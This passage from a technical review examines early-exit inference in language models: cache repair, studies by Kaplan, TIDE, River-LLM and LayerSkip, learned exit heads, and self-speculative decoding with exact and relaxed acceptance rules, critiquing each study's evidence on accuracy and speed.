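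The depth of the cache can greatly affect the accuracy of generated answers. In *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a model that runs the same 48 layers four times per token and keeps a separate cache for each pass. The model solved 74.9 percent of GSM8K problems when every token ran only the first two passes. It solved 85.3 percent when it predicted new tokens with only the last two passes but completed all four for the cache before moving on. On fixed text, the two versions agreed with the full model on 95.4 and 98.4 percent of tokens, so a 3-point difference in token agreement accompanied a difference of about 10 points in problems solved.

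Those runs differed in which passes they used for the prediction as well as in the cache, and fine-tuning had prepared the model to skip the early passes. Another test by Jin and colleagues isolates the cache better. When they combined keys from the first pass with values from the fourth, the model predicted the end of the text at every position. A repair therefore has to supply keys and values that fit together, not just accurate values.

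### Every token from the middle layer

Kaplan tested the simplest scheme on a 24-layer model, taking every token from the fitted readout at layer 12. Generation never runs the upper layers or reads their cache, so errors can spread only through the text.

The unmodified model then measured the text's perplexity at 178, compared with 1.70 for text that the full model had written. The text stayed coherent for a median of about eight tokens, where "coherent" means that the text had not passed a fixed limit on how unlikely it could become.

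Kaplan attributes the collapse to feedback. About three in ten early tokens fell outside the full model's set of likely tokens. Each of these moved the text further from the data used to fit the readout, which made another error more likely.

To test this, Kaplan took 2,494 positions from the degraded output, recorded what the full model would have predicted at each, and refitted the readout on them. Perplexity fell from 178 to 16.0, which supports the diagnosis, but the text still stayed coherent for only nine tokens. Kaplan concludes that the failure is structural. This is plausible, because if errors were independent, a readout would have to choose an acceptable token 99.7 percent of the time to have an even chance of writing 200 in a row. But the experiment is a weak test of how much refitting can achieve, because it refitted the readout only once, on very little text. Perplexity is also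 an imperfect measure of recovery, since repetitive text is easy to predict.

Running the full network when the readout's top probability was low helped more than running it at regular intervals. With half the full model's computation, a fixed schedule gave a perplexity of 14.4, while an exit threshold on the top probability, which Kaplan calls a confidence gate, gave 3.2.

### Sixty arithmetic problems

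A model with low perplexity can still give wrong answers, so Kaplan tested three models on 60 arithmetic word problems that were not used to fit the readouts. The gate was at half depth, and state propagation filled the cache. The percentages in brackets give the share of tokens that exited early.

| Model | Full model | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 of 60 | 10 (55%) | 11 (46%) |
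| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 of 60 | 12 (69%) | 34 (57%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 of 60 | 28 (78%) | 40 (74%) |

A stricter threshold recovered 22 answers in the larger Qwen model but only one in the smaller one. Even at 0.85, every model lost at least a third of its correct answers.

The system solved only 12 of the 60 problems, although arithmetic had looked like one of the safest uses of early exit when measured one token at a time. On text written by the full 7-billion-parameter model, about 87 percent of the readout's tokens were acceptable with no threshold. (Kaplan's text gives 0.874 and the appendix 0.870.) A threshold of 0.39 raised this to 90 percent, so tokens that pass a threshold of 0.7 should do even better. If 69 percent of tokens exit early and fewer than a tenth of those are unacceptable, more than 93 percent of all tokens should be acceptable.

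One reason is that the few tokens that contain the answer have little effect on average agreement. Five wrong tokens in 200 lower it by only 2.5 percentage points.

Errors also have many chances to occur. If each token were right 99 percent of the time and errors were independent, the chance of 200 tokens without an error would be

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13.$$

Fewer than 87 percent of the answers would be wrong, because many errors only replace one suitable word with another. If only five tokens in each answer mattered, 99 percent reliability on each would leave $0.99^5$, or 95 percent, of the answers intact. For only 12 of 60 answers to be correct, the model would have to get each of those five tokens right only about 72 percent of the time.

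Many responses appear to have gone wrong well before the final digits. In a separate generation test at the 0.7 threshold, the 7-billion-parameter model's arithmetic text stayed coherent for a median of 56 tokens, while a typical answer has about 200. On the mileage problem, the gated system began with a plausible explanation of how to divide, then wrote "Miles: 1000", a number that was not in the question, and later repeated itself. Isolated wrong digits would not produce text like this, so feedback probably caused much of the loss.

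Kaplan did not separate the two kinds of feedback in this test. Running the upper layers only to fill the cache, while still writing the early tokens, would have shown how much of the damage came from the repair. The scoring may also have counted too many calculations as wrong. A response was correct if the right number was among its last three numbers, so one that reached the answer and then gave three or more other numbers would have failed.

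The time saved was modest by comparison. Kaplan estimates that the larger Qwen model generated arithmetic text 1.38 times as fast at a threshold of 0.85, where it lost 26 of its 60 answers. A laptop test measured a speed-up of 1.35 times at the same exit rate, but the test imposed the exits instead of computing them from confidence.

This is a preprint by one author, covering three models with at most 8 billion parameters and one kind of problem with checkable answers. The problems came from ten templates, and the full models solved all of them, so the test could not have shown an improvement. Sixty problems are too few to distinguish 10 correct answers from 11, but enough to show a large loss. For 12 correct answers out of 60, a standard 95 percent confidence interval is about 12 to 32 percent, far below the full models' 100 percent.

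### Harder problems and ordinary prose

Kaplan (2026) followed this with a broader test of Qwen2.5-7B in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*. Computation for each generated token stopped at layer 15 of 28, and a fitted linear map reconstructed the missing cache entries. A second version also recomputed the last 16 entries exactly after every 16 tokens, a step Kaplan calls a refill. The full model answered each question twice, with random sampling, to show how much its results vary by chance.

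| Version | Arithmetic, same outcome as the first run | Harder mathematics solved | Programs passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, first run | – | 19 of 27 | 8 of 13 |
| Full model, second run | 40 of 40 | 15 of 27 | 7 of 13 |
| All weights stored in 4 bits | 40 of 40 | 18 of 27 | 6 of 13 |
| Early exit | 32 of 40 | 4 of 27 | 0 of 13 |
| Early exit with refill | 40 of 40 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 13 |

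The refill removed the loss on simple arithmetic but hardly helped on harder problems, so testing the second version only on arithmetic would have missed the remaining loss.

Prose also got worse. Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, rated the responses on a seven-point scale without knowing which system had produced them. Ratings for English explanations fell by an average of 1.16 points without the refill and 0.69 with it. Ratings for the harder problems fell by 3.29 points without it and 2.54 with it. On the problems with checkable answers, the ratings matched the checks well, and no wrong answer received 6 or more.

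The arithmetic result is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. In the follow-up, stopping every token early preserved 32 of 40 outcomes, but in the earlier paper, stopping 69 percent of tokens early in the same model left only 12 of 60 answers correct. The runs differed in problems, exit layer, sampling and cache repair. The follow-up used the first 40 prompts of a set, and the earlier paper had used the first 48 prompts of that set to fit readouts. Kaplan doesn't say what text the new components were fitted on, but if it was those same prompts, the arithmetic score is too favourable.

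The role of the cache is also unclear. If every token stops at layer 15, generation doesn't use the cache entries above that layer, and the paper doesn't explain how repairing them could change the output. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the harm that stopping at layer 15 does to whole responses than of the effect of refilling the cache. Early exit also saved no time in this implementation, taking about 12.9 milliseconds per token compared with 12.4 for the full model.

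Kaplan also reports an earlier test of whether confidence identifies the tokens that affect the outcome. The model's average confidence was 0.999 for digits and 0.989 for punctuation marks. Replacing a token with a plausible alternative changed the judged outcome at 23.3 percent of digit positions but only 3.3 percent of punctuation positions. A confidence threshold treats the two almost identically, even though an error in a digit is about seven times as likely to change the outcome.

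### TIDE

Some recent papers report far better results. *TIDE* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) reports that 98 to 99 percent of generated tokens exit early while the model still solves a multi-step mathematics problem. The method attaches a small network, called a router, to every fourth layer of a frozen model. Each router learns to predict whether the state at its layer is almost the same as the final one (cosine similarity above 0.98). Training the routers takes under three minutes on one graphics processor. During generation, the system uses the state from the first layer whose router gives a high enough score.

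But TIDE skips no layers during generation. It runs the full network for every token before the routers select which layer's state to turn into a prediction. This keeps the cache complete and so avoids the second kind of feedback, but it gives up the main saving. Jaber and Jaber acknowledge this and leave skipping layers to future work.

All the early exits during generation were at "layer 31" of a 32-layer model. The paper numbers layers from zero, and its algorithm reads the state after the chosen layer, so these exits used the final state and, as expected, the answer did not change. Even if "layer 31" meant the second-to-last layer, these exits would show very little about predictions from the middle of the network.

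The evidence on quality also comes from a single problem, about buying apples and oranges. The measured speed changes were small and mixed. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, throughput rose by 6.6 percent when generating one text at a time but fell by 16.3 percent with eight at a time. On a Qwen model of similar size, it rose by 5.0 and 8.1 percent, respectively. Every layer still runs, so the gains cannot come from skipping layers. Jaber and Jaber attribute them to a shorter output path and more efficient code. TIDE shows that routers are quick to train, but it does not yet test whether generation can safely depend on them.

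### River-LLM

Shen and Zou offer much stronger evidence. Their system, River-LLM, ran 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast as the original models on mathematics and programming tasks, lost fairly little accuracy, and needed no extra training.

After an "exit", River-LLM runs copies of the remaining layers that store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and run 2.4 times as fast as the originals. Each copy writes its keys and values into the cache slot of the layer it replaces, so the cache has no gaps to repair. These entries stay close to the originals, with an average cosine similarity above 0.97. The model's ordinary output head then produces the token from the last copy's state.

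River-LLM's exit signal is the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. If it exceeds a threshold, the token moves to the 4-bit copies of the layers. Kaplan found a similar signal almost useless for telling whether an early token was acceptable. River-LLM uses it for an easier task, predicting how much error the 4-bit layers will add. Even for this task, it is only moderately predictive. Similarity at the first layer had a correlation of 0.55 with the accuracy of the last layer's cached values.

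The next table gives the results on GSM8K. The middle columns show a version that runs every layer in 4 bits, which is the main comparison.

| Model | Original accuracy | All layers in 4 bits | Speed-up | River-LLM | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 25.1% | 2.31× | 29.3% | 2.16× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2% | 69.8% | 1.88× | 74.4% | 1.78× |
| Phi4-mini | 82.1% | 75.9% | 1.92× | 81.0% | 1.61× |
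| Ministral3 8B | 84.5% | 84.1% | 1.86× | 84.3% | 1.77× |

The 4-bit weights account for the whole speed-up, and selectively using full precision recovers some of the accuracy they lose. How much it recovers depends on the compression method. With a better method on Llama 3.1 8B, River-LLM's advantage over running every layer in 4 bits fell from 4.6 points to 1.1, with scores of 77.3 and 76.2 percent.

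The signal may matter less than the design suggests. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the average number of layers a token ran in full precision was between 2.2 and 3.1 on all eight benchmarks. A system that always ran the first three layers in full precision might do about as well, but Shen and Zou do not report that control. On GSM8K, a stricter threshold raised the average to 27 of the 32 layers, but accuracy was 75.6 percent, still below the original 78.2 percent.

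River-LLM also shows that a few mismatched tokens need not ruin a response. On GSM8K, where responses average more than 100 tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model using River-LLM chose the same next token as the original 98.03 percent of the time. If mismatches were independent, only about 14 percent of 100-token responses would be identical to the original. Yet accuracy fell only from 33.5 to 29.3 percent, so most mismatches must have been harmless or balanced by others that corrected an error. This is still a loss of one correct answer in eight, more than a 98 percent match rate might suggest.

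### Why the results differ

The two systems differ mainly in how much computation they leave out. Kaplan's gate skips half the layers for most arithmetic tokens, and later tokens read approximate cache entries. River-LLM runs the upper layers with approximate arithmetic, so they can still bring in information from the prompt and revise the prediction. Its results are consistent with Kaplan's, because Kaplan's own 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B showed no measurable loss. River-LLM's results support running later layers in lower precision, but they provide little evidence about the accuracy of a prediction taken at layer 3.

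FlexEE comes closer to a counterexample because it does skip layers. On a set of open-ended questions, a judge model gave Llama 3 8B an average score of 6.39 with early exit and 6.41 without it. But earlier training had made the models' intermediate layers easier to decode, and Xie and colleagues set each layer's threshold so that at least 99 percent of accepted tokens matched the full model on calibration text. Tokens still ran through an average of 26 of the 32 layers. The system was about 1.25 times as fast with all its weights in fast memory, and 2.8 times as fast with half of them in slow memory, where each skipped layer saves more time. These results suggest that late, cautious exits in a suitably trained model can avoid most of the damage that Kaplan found.

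Shen and Zou score multiple-choice benchmarks by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to fixed answers. The model generates no text, so an early error cannot affect later tokens. River-LLM's scores on these tasks were mostly within two points of the original model's. The mathematics and programming tasks are the better test of this effect because the model writes out its answers.

Even a test on generated text can miss errors if it only measures word overlap. Miao and colleagues trained a small T5 model to exit early and used it to summarise news. With one exit rule, its summaries had an overlap score of 0.77 with the full model's, so the wording had changed considerably. Yet their overlap with the reference summaries was 0.350, against 0.352 for the full model. When the model always stopped halfway through the decoder, the score was 0.344. Either the second half of the decoder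 adds almost nothing on this task, or the score is too coarse to detect what it adds. Checking the names and numbers in each summary against the article would help show which is true.

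## Models trained to predict early, and early drafts checked by the full model

Most of the models that got fewer answers right with early exit had not been trained to predict from a middle layer. Ordinary training computes the loss only from the last layer's prediction. Developers can change the training so that early layers also learn to predict. They can also use early layers only to draft text, which the full model then checks.

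### Losses at several layers

The usual way to train early predictions is to add a loss at each exit. If $J_\ell$ is the log loss of the prediction at layer $\ell$ and $w_\ell$ is its weight, training minimises

$$J = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell J_\ell, \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 1.$$

All exits share the layers below them, so their losses can favor different values for the same weights. Suppose a single shared weight $\theta$ gives the last layer a loss of $(\theta-1)^2$ and an early exit a loss of $\theta^2$. Training for the last layer alone sets $\theta$ to 1. Training on 0.8 times the last layer's loss plus 0.2 times the early exit's sets $\theta$ to 0.8. The early exit's loss then falls from 1 to 0.64, but the last layer's rises from 0 to 0.04.

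Li and Zhu (2026), in *ACL*, describe three ways to train a version of BERT with a classifier at every layer. Joint training updates the network and all its classifiers together. Two-stage training first trains the network with only the last classifier, then freezes both and trains the earlier classifiers. Freezing them protects the final prediction, but it also means the second stage can't change what the early states contain. Fitting a tuned lens is like this second stage. The third method alternates between the two.

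Layers near the top need little extra training. In *Tuning Language Models by Mixture-of-Depths Ensemble*, Luo and Specia (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on science questions using the predictions of one late layer at a time, with a small additional loss that pulled those predictions towards the last layer's. The late layers' losses started higher than the last layer's but ended close to it. When Luo and Specia combined the predictions of several late layers, using the last three or four worked best overall. A wider range helped on easy science questions but hurt on GSM8K.

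They also report generating text up to 1.6 times as fast by using only some of the last six layers. Skipping layers can't explain all of this speed-up, because even stopping at the first of those six would save only 5 of 32 layers, making generation at most 1.19 times as fast.

### LayerSkip

Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, tried to make the whole network depend less on its upper layers. Their recipe has two parts, and the first is layer dropout, which skips layers at random during training. With layers numbered from 0 to $L-1$, layer $\ell$ computes

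$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + m_\ell f_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad \mathbb{P}(m_\ell = 0) = p_{\max}\big(2^{\ell/(L-1)} - 1\big),$$

where $f_\ell$ is what the layer would normally add and $m_\ell$ is either 0 or 1. With $p_{\max} = 0.1$ and 32 layers, training skips the last layer for 10 percent of samples, a middle layer for about 4 percent, and the first layer never. Because an upper layer is sometimes missing, the network can't leave an essential step entirely to it.

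The second part is an early-exit loss. Every layer uses the model's own final normalisation and unembedding, so the method adds no output heads. The weight of each layer's loss grows roughly with the square of its depth. For Llama 2 7B, the middle layer's loss has about a fifth of the last layer's weight. Elhoushi and colleagues found that applying the loss at every layer in every training step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so they apply it to a rotating subset of layers, which for Llama 2 7B is one layer in eight at each step.

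They trained Llama 2 7B in this way on a further 52 billion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 419 billion. The table compares the original models with the retrained ones. HellaSwag, like MMLU, is a multiple-choice test, while TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions require the model to write an answer.

| Test | Llama 2 7B, full depth | Llama 2 7B, half depth | Llama 3 8B, full depth | Llama 3 8B, half depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
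| HellaSwag | 57.0 → 56.6% | 31.5 → 43.8% | 60.0 → 59.2% | 28.0 → 44.8% |
| MMLU | 46.0 → 43.1% | 38.9 → 40.2% | 66.5 → 60.5% | 27.6 → 38.1% |
| TriviaQA | 58.5 → 56.8% | 0.6 → 11.8% | 65.5 → 62.5% | 0 → 14.8% |
| NaturalQuestions | 25.1 → 23.2% | 0.1 → 4.1% | 30.3 → 27.5% | 0 → 4.6% |

Training to predict early made the middle layers easier to decode. In Llama 2 7B, perplexity on Wikipedia at half depth fell from 1,900 to 8.1. But the 1,900 comes from using the raw unembedding, and a fitted readout would have achieved part of this drop without changing the model.

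Written answers remained far worse than at full depth. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest this is because errors compound and the model has many more tokens to choose from. The half-depth model also predicts single tokens less well, with a perplexity of 8.1 compared with the full model's 4.3.

At full depth, performance dropped slightly for Llama 2 but more for Llama 3, which lost 6 points on MMLU and fell from 54.2 to 45.0 percent on GSM8K. Elhoushi and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's middle layers were harder to correct because their perplexity started at about 110,000. The new training text, which the original models did not receive, could also be responsible.

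A separate experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model suggests that longer training is one cause of unreadable middle layers. As the number of training tokens grew, the last layer's perplexity fell but the middle layer's rose sharply. Adding the early-exit loss prevented the rise. The rise without that loss fits Wei and colleagues' finding that the middle layers of Pythia grow less similar to the output during pretraining.

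Training for early prediction helped most on a narrow task. Elhoushi and colleagues fine-tuned a 24-layer model on TOPv2, a task that requires converting requests into exact structured commands. When stopped halfway through its layers, the model got no commands right with ordinary fine-tuning and 79.4 percent right with LayerSkip. The full model's accuracy dropped from 85.9 to 82.9 percent with LayerSkip. Both versions had the same training data, so the drop was not due to new text.

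### Exits for classification

A system that classifies text can stop partway through the input as well as partway through the layers. Hůla, Adamczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference*, do both with customer reviews. Their system runs the first sentence through a few layers, then adds a sentence and a few more layers at each step. A small classifier at each layer predicts the rating. If its top class leads the second by a wide enough margin, the system adds that margin to the class's running score. The system stops once any class's score passes a threshold.

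The new method was compared with always exiting at the first layer whose average accuracy was within two percentage points of the best layer's. When four frozen models sorted computer game reviews into two classes, this fixed exit reduced computation by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, and the new method reduced it by a factor of 3.1 to 5.8. On product reviews sorted into five classes, the new method failed to reach the required accuracy with either Llama model.

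A rule that chose a layer for each review could do better than the fixed exit by stopping earlier on easy reviews, so the fixed exit is not the upper limit for such rules, as Hůla and colleagues call it. They counted operations instead of measuring time, and they appear to have searched about 250 threshold settings on the test reviews, so the reported gains may be too high.

Their fine-tuning results show that training with a loss at every layer doesn't guarantee better early predictions. On three-class reviews, this training raised the best accuracy of Google's Gemma model from 74 to 78 percent but made predictions based on early layers and few sentences less accurate. The saving from the two-dimensional method fell from a factor of 4.6 to 1.9. LayerSkip did no better than these fine-tuned models with a fixed exit in any of six comparisons.

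### A model that chooses its exit

Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (*A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning*, 2026) train a model to decide at which layer to stop. They want models to do more of their reasoning in visible text instead of hidden computation, so that people can monitor it. They have not yet tested whether monitoring improves.

They add a small exit head at every fifth layer, which gives the probability of stopping there. The model draws its decision at random from that probability, and state propagation fills the cache above the exit. In the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate its original full-depth output and to stop where an early prediction is close to it. The target probability of stopping at layer $k$, if the model has not stopped already, is

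$$s_k = 2\big(1 - \sigma(c\,D_k)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $D_k$ is the KL divergence between the predictions at layer $k$ and the last layer, and $c$ sets how strict the rule is. If the two predictions are identical, the target is 1. If the divergence is 1, the target is 0.54 with $c = 1$ but only 0.04 with $c = 4$.

On 50 mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with $c = 1$ stopped early on 47 percent of tokens but skipped only 6.4 percent of its layers, because most of the exits were near the top. GPT-5 rated the coherence of its answers at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 8.9 for the original model. The most lenient setting skipped 22.4 percent of layers, but the coherence rating fell to 1.1.

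The second stage uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and a penalty that grows with the average exit layer. In Qwen3-4B, the average share of layers used fell from 98 to about 95 percent, mostly because the model learned to skip the last layer. Accuracy on questions about what other people believe rose from 47 percent to between 55 and 60 percent. The reward for correct answers alone could have caused this gain, and Pavlova and colleagues report no run without the exit penalty. Each evaluation used only 60 prompts. A model can learn to control its exits, but the savings so far are small.

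### Drafting with the lower layers

In speculative decoding, a fast model drafts several tokens and a slower model checks them all at once. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) uses a separate small model to generate the draft. Elhoushi and colleagues propose a self-speculative version, in which the lower layers of the model that checks the draft also generate it.

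Suppose a 32-layer model has written "75 / 5 =" and uses its first 8 layers to draft four tokens. It runs those layers one token at a time and drafts "15", "miles", "per" and "hour". The other 24 layers then process the positions of "=", "15", "miles" and "per" together. This gives the full model's prediction for each of the four drafted tokens:

| Drafted token | Full model's top token | Result |
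|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | accept |
| miles | miles | accept |
| per | per | accept |
| hour | gallon | replace with "gallon" |

The model adds "15 miles per gallon" to the text and starts a new draft after "gallon". If "miles" had been the first error, the model would have replaced it and discarded "per" and "hour", because it had checked those tokens with "miles" before them.

The four new tokens took 56 sequential layer steps, 32 to draft and 24 to check, compared with 128 for ordinary generation. The total arithmetic is about the same, because all four positions still pass through all 32 layers. Checking the positions together saves time because the processor often has to wait for the model's weights to arrive from memory during generation, and the check loads each upper layer's weights only once for all four positions.

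Checking drafts with the full model also avoids both kinds of feedback that damage unchecked early exit. No unverified token stays in the text, and the upper layers compute their own cache entries for every token kept.

### Why a bad draft can't change the output

If the model always picks its most probable token, the system keeps a drafted token only when it is the full model's top token after the same text, and otherwise replaces it with that top token. The output is therefore the same as what the full model would have written on its own.

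Sampling needs a more careful rule, because the full model may produce any of several tokens. Let $q(x)$ and $p(x)$ be the probabilities that the draft and the full model, respectively, assign to token $x$. Leviathan and colleagues accept a drafted token with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. After a rejection, they draw a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, p(x)-q(x))$.

The chance of drafting and accepting $x$ is $\min(p(x), q(x))$. The total chance of rejection is one minus the sum of these values over all tokens, which equals $\sum_v \max(0, p(v)-q(v))$. That sum is also what the replacement step divides by, so it cancels:

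$$\mathbb{P}(\text{output } x) = \min(p(x), q(x)) + \max(0, p(x)-q(x)) = p(x).$$

In the earlier three-token example, the full model gives "15", "75" and "5" probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while the halfway layer gives them 0.39, 0.47 and 0.14. The system always keeps a drafted "15", but it keeps "75" only about half the time and "5" about two thirds of the time. It rejects 28 percent of all drafts and always replaces them with "15", the only token that is less probable at the halfway layer than in the full model. The total probability of "15" is therefore 0.39 + 0.28 = 0.67. The other two tokens' final probabilities also match the full model's exactly.

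*A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends the proof from single tokens to whole sequences. The proof makes no assumption about how good or well calibrated the draft is. An overconfident early layer slows the system, but the system doesn't need an exit threshold to protect its output.

How much slower depends on how many drafts the system accepts. If it accepts each drafted token with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, and drafts $\gamma$ tokens at a time, one check produces on average

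$$\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens. This counts an extra token that the full model can supply when it accepts the whole draft. With four drafted tokens, the average is 3.4 for an acceptance rate of 0.8 and 1.9 for a rate of 0.5. In the 32-layer example, an error in the first drafted token would mean 56 layer steps for one new token, compared with 32 in ordinary generation.

Rejected tokens also waste arithmetic. Leviathan and colleagues calculate that with an acceptance rate of 0.8, five drafted tokens and drafting that takes no time, generation would be 3.69 times as fast but use 1.63 times as much arithmetic. The method therefore suits hardware with spare processing capacity.

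### Speed and accuracy in practice

Elhoushi and colleagues tested early exit on TOPv2, both with and without the full model checking the drafts. The model took 36 milliseconds per token with ordinary fine-tuning and no early exit.

| Layers used for the draft | Accuracy, unchecked | Time per token, unchecked | Drafted tokens accepted | Accuracy, checked | Time per token, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
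| 18 of 24 | 83.3% | 28 ms | 98.9% | 82.9% | 29 ms |
| 12 of 24 | 79.4% | 19 ms | 97.6% | 82.9% | 22 ms |
| 6 of 24 | 62.9% | 10 ms | 76.0% | 82.9% | 18 ms |

When the full model checks the draft, accuracy is the same at every draft depth. Even a six-layer draft was worthwhile, although the full model rejected many of its tokens, because it was so fast to produce.

The check guarantees that the output matches the full model's, so it replaces correct drafted tokens wherever the full model is wrong. On TOPv2, the unchecked 18-layer exit scored 0.4 points higher than the checked version, though the difference may be chance. Because the check uses the full model after retraining with LayerSkip, it can't recover the 3 points that model lost in the retraining.

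Speed-ups were similar for longer texts. With Llama 2 7B, drafting with the first 8 layers made generating news summaries 1.86 times as fast and generating code 1.83 times as fast. The full model accepted about two thirds of the drafted tokens. Word overlap with the reference summaries was 0.078, compared with 0.079 for the original model and 0.012 for exiting at layer 8 without a check. Code was also scored by word overlap, which is weak evidence of whether the programs worked.

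### Looser acceptance rules

An exact check often rejects harmless tokens, such as "Split" in place of "Divide", and discards everything drafted after them. Relaxed rules accept more of these tokens, but the output then no longer follows the full model's distribution.

*Hibana* (2026) changes the acceptance probability to $\min(1, e^s p(x)/q(x))$, but only for tokens that the full model ranks near the top. Setting $s = 0$ gives the exact rule. At $s = 0.5$, the number of tokens accepted per check rose by 26 to 43 percent, and the paper reports no clear loss of accuracy. Its drafts came from a module trained to predict several tokens ahead, but the same rule would work with drafts from early layers. In the three-token example, the changed rule could raise the chance of the wrong answer "75" from 24 to 40 percent.

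Other rules accept any drafted token that is plausible enough under the full model. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) shows that the output then follows the draft's probabilities, restricted to the plausible tokens. Suppose a token counts as plausible if the full model gives it at least a tenth of the top token's probability. All three tokens in the example qualify, so the system accepts every draft and writes "75" 47 percent of the time.

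Restricting a model to plausible tokens can itself improve its answers, so a fair test applies the same restriction to the full model. In that comparison, the looser rule lost 0.38 percentage points on GSM8K and 6.67 on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Testing a looser rule only on easy problems can therefore make it seem to lose almost no accuracy.

Rules like *Hibana*'s did better in these tests because they limit how far a token's probability can rise above the probability the full model gives it. On a programming test with a 72-billion-parameter model and a much smaller draft model, versions with such a limit solved 75 to 76 percent of problems and accepted about 5.5 tokens per check. Versions without it accepted 6 to 9 tokens per check but solved only 50 to 66 percent of problems.

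A trained judge can instead decide which mismatched tokens to keep. In some settings, using a judge trained mostly on mathematics produced more accurate answers to mathematics problems than exact checking did. Exact checking could not have produced this improvement because it reproduces the full model's mistakes. The judge's advantage varied between subjects and depended on the mix of training problems.
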